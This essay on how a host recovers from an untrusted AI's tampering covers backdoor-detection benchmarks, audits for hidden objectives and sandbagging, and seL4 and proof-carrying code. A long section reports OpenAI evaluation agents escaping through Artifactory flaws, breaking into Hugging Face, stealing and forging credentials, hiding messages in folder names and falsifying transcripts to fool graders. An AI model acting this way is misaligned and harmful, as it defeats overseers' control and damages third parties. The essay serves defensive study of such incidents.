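Quesma's later results table, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 26 models. One version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found 49% with a false-alarm rate of 17%. If the server owner initially put the chance of a backdoor at 20%, a clean result would lower it to about 12% with the OpenAI model and 13% with Google's. An alarm from Google's model would raise it only to about 42%.

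These figures are rough because the benchmark has only 33 tasks, and only some of them use clean programs. A model with no false alarms on so few programs could still raise some on others. AI companies have since released stronger models that the table doesn't cover. But a higher score on these tasks would not give the owner a value for d, because the people who planted the backdoors made little effort to hide them.

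Grabowski and colleagues think practical malware detection needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, because most software is clean. That standard suits a company that scans everything it installs. An owner with one suspect server can tolerate a far higher rate if someone can investigate the alarms.

### Looking for hidden habits in AI models

An intervener that alters an AI model may leave behind a habit that appears only in certain situations. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a contest in which human teams examined a model with a concealed objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it. Three of the four teams discovered this, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

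People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which they could run repeatedly. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator could question a model at length and then make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

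The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The most useful extra tool raised the rate to 58%. It had a second AI write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Another tool, from the earlier contest, made the suspect model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When made to write as a user, it wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. An investigator with an automated version of this tool followed up that clue and found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs, but rarely found it through conversation alone.

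Tools for examining the model's internal activity raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on the hardest. Some of the tools produced so much irrelevant material that the investigator followed false leads. In other cases, the investigator had the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with dnsmasq.

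The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behavior and then received stronger training against confessing. An intervener could choose whichever method was harder to detect, and the host wouldn't know which one it had used.

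Every model in AuditBench had a planted behavior, so the experiment doesn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed models that hid their abilities with harmless decoys. Human investigators judged one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could also train the models.

### A searcher as capable as the intervener

A host could try to close the capability gap by using an AI as capable as the intervener to do the search. AuditBench suggests that this would help less than it seems. Claude Haiku 4.5 is newer and probably more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, yet even with its best tool it failed to find the planted habit in 42% of runs. It had to guess which of many possible habits to test for, while the people who trained the model only had to choose one. The secret key to a cryptographic backdoor gives an intervener a much larger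 advantage of this kind.

The only searcher available to the host that is as capable as the intervener might be a copy of the intervener. None of these experiments tested whether a model reports backdoors planted by another copy of itself. Engels and colleagues raise a related concern about Debate, where two advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's errors.

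The searchers also had an advantage that the server owner lacks. AuditBench's investigator knew there was one planted behavior to find, but the owner doesn't know whether the AI left anything behind, or how many things. If a search finds one backdoor, the owner has more reason to suspect another.

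## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and took control of part of the infrastructure of OpenAI, their developer. Unlike in the experiments, nobody had a list of what the attacker had planted. Both companies then had to decide which machines, files and keys they could still trust.

OpenAI described the incident in a technical report in August 2026. It had been measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents ran with some safeguards switched off and without direct internet access. They got out through flaws in Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and looked for material that would help them pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for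 Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to a cluster (a group of computers managed together) and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July.

### What stayed behind at Hugging Face

On 11 July an agent wrote a script for the machines it had broken into. Every five seconds the script fetched new commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, ran them and uploaded the results to the same place. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents also set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines.

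A rebuild could remove these programs, but not the passwords and keys the agents had collected for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. The agents had also copied a key that the company used to sign access tokens, which its services accept instead of a password. With that key they could make valid tokens of their own.

| What the agents left or took | Where it was | What removes it |
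|---|---|---|
| Scripts that fetched and ran new commands | Hugging Face's servers | Rebuilding the servers |
| Passwords, tokens and keys | Copies outside the company | Replacing every one |
| A key for signing new tokens | Copies outside the company | Replacing the key; cancelling individual tokens doesn't help |
| An outside computer enrolled in the private network | Another company's cloud service | Removing the device and replacing the key that enrolled it |
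| Private benchmark data, encrypted and split into five parts | A public dataset on Hugging Face's site | Deleting it, unless somebody has already copied it |
| Four private code repositories | Copies outside the company | Nothing |

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. This was sensible, because a single missed key can let an intruder back in. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company's controls refused 84 operations against its stores of keys, but the agents still got one object containing 136 keys. If investigators correctly identify each stolen key 99% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they have about a one in four chance (0.99¹³⁶) of identifying all 136. Replacing every credential the agents could have read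 avoids the risk of missing one.

Hugging Face later got an outside test of this work, which hosts rarely do. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another service. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). According to OpenAI's report, Hugging Face had already replaced two credentials. The replacement had worked for those two, but the agents had also passed data through many other places, including public paste sites and more than a hundred single-use web addresses.

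### What "verified clean" could rest on

In the 16 July statement, Hugging Face said its software supply chain, meaning its container images and published packages, "was verified clean". A container image is a stored copy of a program with everything it needs to run. The company made a weaker claim about the public models and datasets on its site, saying it had "found no evidence of tampering".

The stronger claim came from checking the published images and packages, which according to noze matched their expected hashes. The strength of this evidence depends on whether Hugging Face had recorded those hashes before the intrusion and stored them where the agents couldn't reach them. If a build system records a new hash for each build, a package that an intruder corrupted during the build will still match its recorded hash, much as TanStack's malicious packages had valid attestations.

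The agents had come close enough to the build system for this to matter, since they had obtained permission to change Hugging Face's source code. OpenAI reports that on 13 July they modified a private repository, opened a draft proposal to change the code, and got the system that automatically tests such proposals to run code that contacted an outside computer. Nobody merged the proposal, and its branch no longer exists.

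According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, unless the review was about changes that reached released software, as Dubach describes it. A reviewer who looked only at existing branches would have missed the deleted one. A log of deleted branches kept by the code-hosting service would be better evidence, since neither company's account suggests that the agents controlled that service.

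So "verified clean" was probably a fair description of the images and packages. But it didn't cover the servers, the stolen secrets or everything that users had uploaded, so it was a narrower claim than many readers may have thought. Dubach makes a similar point about the company's other findings, arguing that the agents could have had write access even if no unauthorised package shipped.

It is harder for Hugging Face to verify that uploaded models have not been tampered with. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset and confirmed that they could be used to change files on the site. If it had altered a model through one of those accounts, the change would have looked like the owner's update. The owner could detect it by comparing the model with a private copy, but Hugging Face had no reason to know which version the owner intended, and examining the weights might reveal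 nothing.

### Reconstructing events from the intruder's logs

Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had done before it could decide what to replace. It published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the details came from the agents' own logs, which were on a computer outside both companies that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while stopping the intrusion.

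The agents had root access on that computer, so they could have edited or deleted the logs. Hugging Face matched the logged actions against records from its own systems. A match is good evidence that an action took place, but an action missing from both sets of records would remain unknown. The company describes the 17,600 as the actions it could recover.

The logs had too many entries to examine by hand. Hugging Face first gave them to leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

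The model also helped decode traffic that the agents had disguised. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team found after working out the key to the disguise. A host that relied on the simple search would have left most of those credentials valid. The larger total includes only what the team learned to decode, so it may also be incomplete.

When Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack, it didn't yet know which model was responsible and thought it might be an open-weight one. As far as it knew, GLM-5.2 could have been a copy of the intruder. The attacking models turned out to come from a different company, which makes it less likely that GLM-5.2 shared their blind spots or would have covered for them.

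OpenAI could read transcripts of the agents' reasoning, which a host normally cannot do. In these transcripts, the agents were often explicit about trying to deceive the automated graders. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied more than a thousand of them for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their data lacked a small part of the agents' activity, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they considered unreliable.

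The investigators evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's repairs or the later attack on its own infrastructure, and they did not check OpenAI's report, so they can't confirm that either of OpenAI's clean-ups worked.

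### Rebuilding what nobody could classify

In its 16 July statement, Hugging Face said it had rebuilt the compromised machines. The eventual rebuild was apparently much larger. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, says the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images. He co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), an analysis for heads of corporate security that drew on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's response team.

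Lee's explanation is that the agents had left pieces of benchmark code all over the systems, which the responders couldn't tell from real rootkits. In ExploitGym, agents attack software, so code from the test looks like an attack even when it does nothing to the machine it is on. The logs also contained long passages of the agents talking to themselves, and some of the evidence described things that had never happened.

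Unlike the server owner, whose scan found nothing, Hugging Face's responders found a great deal but couldn't tell which parts mattered. Searching such a system requires judging every suspicious fragment, and one wrong judgement can leave a working backdoor in place. Rebuilding avoids those judgements, just as replacing the embassy's equipment ended the leak before anyone had found a bug. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2026) recommended rebuilding from known good images rather than reconstructing steps that the agents might have made up.

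Hugging Face still had to decide how much to rebuild. Its confidence in the other two-thirds presumably depended on its reconstruction of where the agents had and hadn't been. The boundary wasn't obvious, since noze reports that the agents reached 181 devices on the company's private network. Reaching a device doesn't mean controlling it, but the rebuild could have missed a machine that the agents did control if it appeared in no surviving log.

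If the comparison of hashes had missed an altered image, the rebuild would have installed it on many machines.

The agents did something similar at OpenAI. From 9 July, they tried to make Artifactory store their own image under the name of a trusted one, and they succeeded. Any computer that requested the trusted image by name could then have received and run theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. A computer that requests an image by a trustworthy hash instead of by name can reject a substitute.

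### OpenAI's first clean-up

OpenAI had already cleaned up after its agents once. On 26 June, the agents had used an unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory and had created two accounts to keep that access. They then installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. They also left notes for one another in Artifactory's files.

The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents using the message board, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that another OpenAI team had seen an agent using the board about a month earlier.

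The agents kept their access for more than a week. They lost it because they had used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, staff found an unauthorised account, repositories that shouldn't have been there, the plugins and several changed settings. They took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and cancelled the agents' credentials. Staff had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July and had blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

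Nothing in OpenAI's description of the incident suggests that the accounts or plugins survived the rebuild. But early on 8 July, about 47 hours after the new server started, agents used it to reach the internet by a different route. By that afternoon they had a new message board. This time they put messages in folder names, which required no administrator access.

OpenAI had removed what the agents left behind, then made Artifactory available again to agents that were good at finding its flaws. OpenAI's report describes four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that agents exploited between 26 June and 13 July. Blocking the first did not fix the other three. The people in charge of the response also hadn't understood the significance of the message board, so they didn't see a need to stop agents from communicating with each other.

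### A stolen key instead of an implant

On 13 July, agents used another of these flaws to run code inside Artifactory and steal the key it used to sign administrator tokens. The first clean-up could not have removed the stolen copy, because it took place a week before the theft. The agents forged a token, and Artifactory accepted it.

Six days later, a different unreleased OpenAI model was taking a separate test. Its agents searched parts of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the network could read without logging in. They found the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it and the code for forging tokens, all left over from the earlier attack. They made a new administrator token, which again gave agents control of the server.

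OpenAI points out that agents that could make new credentials at will didn't need to keep an implant running. Between 13 and 19 July, a search for malicious programs or unknown accounts could have found neither even though the agents could still get in. A forged token has a valid signature, so the server cannot distinguish it from one it issued. Replacing the signing key would have made the stolen copies useless, but OpenAI had no reason to replace it until it learned of the theft.

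The files in storage were easier to find than a copy on a stranger's computer would have been, and a searcher who recognised them could have deleted them. But the agents had also published the key on an outside site, and deleting the files would not have removed that copy.

The second group of agents, which came from another model, had no part in the theft and only found what was left behind. A host that has permanently shut out an intervener can therefore still be at risk from whoever next finds the intervener's residue, including the host's own AI systems.

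In a less serious example on 9 July, agents got Artifactory to issue access tokens valid for a year. They tried to use these to become administrators and failed. The tokens would still have stayed valid for many months after the evaluation if nobody had cancelled them or removed the server.

### The second clean-up

OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual requests at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In between, agents gained root access to the machine that ran Artifactory, created another administrator account and read 956 secrets from a central store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

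The first alert came more than two hours before the agents obtained those credentials, so the theft casts no doubt on it. Any reassuring results from the same tool between the theft and OpenAI's replacement of the credentials are less reliable, because an intruder with the credentials might be able to interfere with the sensors' reports. OpenAI doesn't say that this happened.

At 17:11 somebody deleted several workloads and disks that the agents had created. The timing suggests that the agents deleted them, since responders had not yet begun to stop the agents. If so, an investigator who looked only at what was running that evening would have missed some of what the agents had built.

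In the early hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had served as message boards. They reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had compromised and began a full rebuild of the affected cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this research environment and reduced the environment's internet connections, which is a form of prior restriction.

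In early July, OpenAI replaced one server and fixed the route it knew about. Its second response was more encouraging because it also replaced the systems around the server, including layers where it might not have recognised residue. The counts of 22 accounts and 311 repositories cover only what responders found, so the rebuild offers the only protection against anything they missed.

OpenAI also moved to contain the models themselves. By 23 July it had shut down the work it knew of that used this family of research models and restricted access to their weights. On 29 July it found another saved version still in light use and shut that down too. The company's first list was therefore incomplete, even though the models were its own and ran on its own computers.

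OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, and Hugging Face used outside forensic specialists. The strongest support for the two accounts is that they match on details that neither company could have got from the other beforehand. Hugging Face's investigators had independently found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside account where the agents stored files. This makes it very likely that both companies were describing the same attack, but it adds little confidence that they found everything, because what the agents left behind was an important source for both.

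### Intruders with a short-term aim

The agents were trying to pass a test, and what they are known to have left behind served that purpose. An administrator account could help them reach the internet, and a script on Hugging Face's servers could bring back more data. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. Neither company has described an attempt to hide something in firmware or leave a backdoor for use years later.

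The agents were also conspicuous. They crashed the server they depended on and carried out about 7,700 of their 17,600 known actions at Hugging Face in a single day. Several of Hugging Face's security tools registered the activity, according to noze, but staff did not at first connect the alerts or treat them as urgent.

The case therefore gives no estimate of d, the detection rate, for an intervener that wants to stay hidden. An equally skilled agent that wanted to keep its access could have stolen one signing key, left no scripts and stopped.

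The activity's start date is also hard to determine, which matters to anyone choosing a backup to restore. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, reported in September that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May. OpenAI's August report had already described an event on that date, in which an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's already public token to look for a missing file it needed.

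On 26 May other agents used exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small program there to relay their web traffic. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. The agents misused ordinary accounts and did not enter Hugging Face's internal systems, so "infiltrated" is probably too strong a word. But they left working software on the site more than six weeks before the first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction. At OpenAI, the earliest file known to have come from an agent in this way dates from 20 April.

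### Whether training can carry residue

The research model behind most of the attack was in training while agents were using the first message board and reaching the internet through Artifactory. In July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the server, agents running that model set up a new board on it. The model may have learned this habit in training, in which case the habit was in its weights and replacing the server could not have removed it.

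Training could have done this without any agent intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes whatever it did in successful attempts more likely. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a hidden software library. The agent found a way into the place where the library was stored, copied it and received full credit, so training reinforced the break-in along with the answer. OpenAI also found cases in which agents left notes in shared systems, other agents discovered them, and the agents began to cooperate through those systems.

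In one training run that contributed to the research model, total unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure also increased over one of the runs. OpenAI thinks this history probably made it easier for the agents to think of a message board in July.

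That is plausible, but the July agents also had a strong reason to invent their own board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with a task no model had solved, plenty of time and a shared server might well have started leaving notes without any earlier practice. The first agents to leave notes, in May, had no earlier practice, although OpenAI believes they were extending a skill they had learned with an official collaboration tool. The July board also used a different technique, so the agents can't simply have been repeating one they had memorised.

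For a direct test, researchers would compare a version of the model saved before agents began using the first board with one saved afterwards. They would give each the same impossible tasks and a fresh server, then count how often each set up a board. OpenAI's published figures cover behaviour within training runs and do not include this comparison.

If training did pass on the habit, it counts as residue and would be unusually hard to remove. As with the server owner's repair, comparing the model with an older copy would show the habit mixed in with legitimate changes, and restoring that copy would discard everything useful the model had learned since. The host would also have to decide how far back to go, and the agents' first known file is more than three weeks older than their first message.

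A behavioural test could easily miss a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when agents run with the instructions and software used in its products. Suppose an agent compromises infrastructure in 10% of research runs but in 0.1% of runs with the product's instructions and software. A tester who ran the product version 100 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no compromise, even though both versions use the same weights.

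OpenAI did not rely on such a test for the research model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. It also plans to improve how it filters AI-generated training data, so that unwanted behavior in one model is less likely to carry over to the next.

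## Limiting the intervener beforehand: seL4 and computers that keep no state

After its second clean-up, OpenAI reduced the research environment's internet connections, so agents there could reach less. Someone who distrusts every later check would consider this the only dependable part of the response, because the rest relied on people finding or replacing what the agents had left.

### The argument against every later check

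The argument is short:

1. Every check reads the host through some channel, such as the kernel's list of files or a memory dump.
2. An intervener with root access controls every channel on the host.
3. Therefore, the host can't trust any check that runs there.

The second premise is true of an ordinary server, except for a few pieces of hardware such as memory with no circuit for rewriting it. But the premise covers only channels on the host, so the argument doesn't rule out checks that use outside channels. For example, the Soviets had no control over the X-ray machines in Maryland, and malware on a firewall can't alter traffic records on other equipment.

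Its defenders can answer that keeping such a channel is itself a way of limiting the intervener beforehand. On this view, an owner who compares the server with a backup stored out of the AI's reach is relying on a limit set before the AI arrived.

That is fair for backups, but it stretches the term "restriction". A remote AI can't add a memory chip, but nobody imposed that limit. If every fact outside the intervener's control counts as a restriction, the argument shows only that a check needs something the intervener didn't control, and people who trust some later checks already accept that.

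The practical disagreement is about how much to restrict the AI. The owner could let it change the whole server and protect only the evidence of what it did. That evidence would be reliable, but the owner might still be unable to tell whether the new code contains a backdoor. The owner could instead limit what the AI may change, which leaves less to examine.

A more capable intervener can study a limit for flaws because the host has to set it beforehand. A later check avoids this weakness, since the host can design it after the intervener has gone. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 through a server they were supposed to use. A limit on a more capable intervener therefore shouldn't depend on the host having thought of every attack, and a mathematical proof can remove some of that dependence.

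### A kernel with a proof

seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel that keeps only the few functions that need full control of the hardware. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the reason: nothing can protect a system from a fault in its kernel, so it helps to have less code there.

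A program on seL4 can do only what its *capabilities* allow. A capability is a token that gives its holder certain rights over one object, such as the right to read a page of memory. The server owner could run the AI as a program with a few capabilities instead of giving it root access.

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The original proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. By 2014, Klein and colleagues were maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications.

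The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification defines what the kernel must do in response to each request.
2. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures.
3. The C code implements them.
4. The binary is what the processor runs.

At each level, the proof shows that the kernel can do only what the level above allows. People wrote most of it by hand, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. Automatic tools prove that the binary matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. If a compiler inserted a backdoor like Thompson's into the verified code, the binary would no longer match the C code and the proof would fail.

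| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the C code meets the specification, including new tools | 20.5 |
| Proving integrity and authority confinement | 0.6 |
| Proving confidentiality, including changes to the kernel and its specification | 3.4 |
| Proving that the binary matches the C code | 2 |

Proving the code correct took about nine times as long as writing it. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take about 6 person-years, since the tools now exist.

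Testing and early use had found 16 defects in seL4's C code, and the proof then uncovered another 144 that they had missed. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification.

### What the theorems establish

The correctness theorem shows that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no program can take it over by sending it a malicious request.

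Two further theorems limit what an untrusted program can do. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, describe *integrity* as an upper bound on what a program can write and *authority confinement* as an upper bound on how its authority can change. Both refer to a policy p, which lists the rights each component has over the others. Suppose a request from the untrusted program moves the system from state s to state s′. If the rights in s are within p, then:

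- the rights in s′ are also within p (authority confinement);
- every difference between s and s′ is one that p permits (integrity).

Since the rights in s′ are still within p, the same reasoning applies to the next request, and so on indefinitely. The policy must meet certain conditions, including that the untrusted program does not have full control of any other component and that no component may pass capabilities to another.

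These theorems hold whatever code the program runs, so an AI's intelligence doesn't help it get around them unless it can make one of their assumptions false. They don't conflict with Rice's theorem, because they concern a single kernel that people designed with a proof in mind. They establish what the AI can't change, without predicting what it will do.

The developers checked the kernel on their own computers before the intervention. Their result still applies afterwards, provided the machine is still running that kernel.

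### Where the proof stops

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have loaded the kernel properly. It also assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it.

A device that writes directly to memory, such as a network card, can bypass the kernel's protections and overwrite the kernel itself. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or behave properly, and the seL4 Foundation says their drivers must be verified for the proof to still hold. If an intervener could change the card's firmware, the integrity theorem would no longer protect the host, even if the owner had written the policy carefully.

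The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no correctness defects in the verified code since the developers completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, it says, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The Foundation has an interest in a good record, but it openly reports the defects in unverified code. The contrast suggests that a more capable intervener would look for flaws there. The unverified code includes support for running on several processor cores at once and for using Intel's virtual machine features. A server owner who wanted to run an ordinary Linux server in a virtual machine on Intel hardware would depend on one or both.

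Secrets have weaker protection than data. The confidentiality theorem limits what one component can learn about another, but it doesn't cover *timing channels*, in which a program works out a secret from how long something takes. In a July talk, *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) presented protection against these channels as ongoing verification work.

Heiser (2026), who helped develop seL4, still calls its verification unrivalled. He reports that safety- and security-critical systems use the kernel, and he discusses practical obstacles to adopting it.

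### A laptop that stores nothing

In *State considered harmful*, the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska (2015) proposed another kind of limit, a laptop that keeps no state of its own. *State* is whatever a device keeps when the power is off. Rutkowska lists several places where a modern laptop keeps it: the hard disk, the chip that holds the start-up firmware, and the memory of the embedded controller, a small processor on the main board. In her design, the firmware would be on a separate "trusted stick" that the user plugs in.

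The Register (2015) reported that malware could not rewrite the start-up firmware because the firmware is read-only from the laptop's side. Everything in the laptop's working memory disappears when the power goes off. Unplugging a stateless computer would therefore remove any implant inside the machine, whereas unplugging a Cisco firewall removed FIRESTARTER only because that implant needed an orderly restart to persist.

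Rutkowska did not claim that this alone was enough, and she set further requirements for the laptop, the stick and the operating system. She was also unsure whether Intel's Management Engine, a separate processor inside Intel's chips that runs the company's own software, would work if its storage were read-only. JesseW (2015), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, quoted her as saying she wants to treat most firmware as untrusted, partly because a PC can hardly start without programs that Intel supplies.

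The user's files still have to be stored somewhere, so the design leaves a smaller place to search for residue. An owner can remove the stick and read it on another computer, which is much easier than reading every chip in a laptop. But a malicious document on the stick remains just as dangerous the next time the computer starts.

Servers in large data centres can come fairly close to this design, because administrators often install their software over the network from one prepared image. But the program that starts the installation may be in the network card's firmware, and an intervener who altered that firmware could interfere with each fresh copy.

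### Write access to one folder

Suppose the server owner suspects that faulty product records are causing the crashes. The AI is allowed to write to the folder that holds those records but not to the firmware, the boot files or the logs. If the limit holds, anything the AI leaves behind can only be in that folder or in whatever later acts on its contents.

The folder itself is manageable, because the owner can compare it with a copy saved beforehand.

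The programs and people that use the folder are much harder to deal with. The web server reads the records to build pages, a backup program copies them, and an employee may open them in a spreadsheet. If the AI knows of a flaw in one of these programs, it can write a record that gives it control of the program when the program reads it. The AI can then make changes using that program's permissions, which may be much wider than its own. The kernel would allow those changes, and seL4's integrity theorem would still be true, because the policy gives the program those rights.

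The owner can work out the worst case by assuming that anything that reads the AI's data might come under its control:

R₀ = the folder

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ, plus everything that a reader of Rₖ can write to

The calculation stops when the set no longer grows. If the web server can write only to a store of finished pages, and the backup program only to the backups, residue could reach the folder, the finished pages, the backups and the two programs' own memory. If a nightly job with administrator rights also imports the records into a database, that job can write to everything, including the boot files, so the AI's narrow permission no longer limits where residue can be. Letting the job write only to the database would fix this, but the set would then have to include everything that reads the database.

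seL4's rules for tracing information work in a similar way. Information can flow from one component to another if the first can affect anything the second is able to observe. Klein and colleagues describe a policy in which information must pass through an intermediate component to get from one side to the other. The owner could put a small checking program between the folder and its readers, and let through only numbers and short plain text in a fixed format. An attack that needs a malformed image or a hidden script would then have no way in.

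The owner could easily overlook some of the folder's readers. The AI can't edit the logs, but the web server may copy part of a faulty record into an error message there. A person or an AI system reading the logs might then follow a false instruction in that message. If the owner trains a model on the records next year, a few poisoned examples could also plant a backdoor in it. A list of today's programs can't include such future readers, so the owner would have to keep treating the folder as untrusted.

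seL4's proof covers the kernel, which controls pages of memory and similar objects, but not the separate program that provides files and folders. A mistake in that program could let the AI write to the wrong folder. The owner would get a firmer guarantee by giving the AI a separate area of memory or a separate disk.

### Code that comes with a proof

If the AI's repair has to include new code, the owner can require evidence about that code. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes a way for a host to run a program from an untrusted source safely:

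1. The host publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which memory a program may use.
2. The producer writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The host runs a simple checker on the program and the proof.
4. If the proof is valid for that exact program, the host runs it.

Suppose a program fills in a table with 100 places, numbered 0 to 99, and the policy forbids writing outside the table. The program starts a counter i at 0. While i is less than n, it writes to place i and then adds 1 to i. To prove the program safe, the producer has to show that i is between 0 and 99 at every write. The counter only rises from 0, so it is never negative. It is below 100 at every write only if n is at most 100. If the program takes n from a customer's order without checking its value, there is no valid proof, and the host rejects the program.

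Checking a proof suits a host that is less capable than the intervener, because checking is mechanical even though finding the proof may take great skill. A valid proof concerns what the code does, so the host doesn't have to know who wrote the code or rely on a signature. Malicious code can carry a valid signature, as TanStack's malicious packages did.

The proof covers only what is in the policy. A program that never writes outside its table can still accept a hidden password. The owner could prevent Thompson's backdoor by adding a rule that the login program accepts a password only if it matches the user's stored record. A rule for "this loan model makes fair decisions" is much harder to write, and the backdoors Goldwasser and colleagues describe are in models of that kind. The intervener must also be unable to tamper with the checker or the computer it runs on.

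### Undoing some actions and keeping others

Restoring a backup erases every later change, including legitimate work. Kim, Wang and colleagues built a system called Retro that tries to undo only the intruder's changes (*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, 2010). While the computer runs normally, Retro records which actions affected which files and programs. After an intrusion, it restores whatever the unwanted actions changed, then repeats the legitimate actions that those changes had influenced.

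For example, an intruder might add an account to the file of users, and an employee might later change a password in the same file. Retro would return the file to its state before the intrusion and then repeat the password change, which removes the extra account but keeps the employee's new password.

An owner who invited an AI in could undo all of its actions and repeat only those that someone has understood and approved, without having to decide which were malicious. This might let people review the repair one step at a time, although many individually harmless steps could still cause harm together.

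The method needs a complete and accurate record that is kept where the AI can't write and started before the intervention. Intrusions also spread between machines. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, extends the method to groups of computers, but it describes an early prototype with preliminary results.

In the dissertation that followed, *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*, Kim (2014) complains that ordinary recovery takes days or weeks and gives "no conclusive guarantee" that every trace is gone. Retro can improve on this only for actions it records.

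### Building AI safety on proofs

Some researchers want proofs of this kind for AI systems themselves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of how an AI's actions affect the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within that model.

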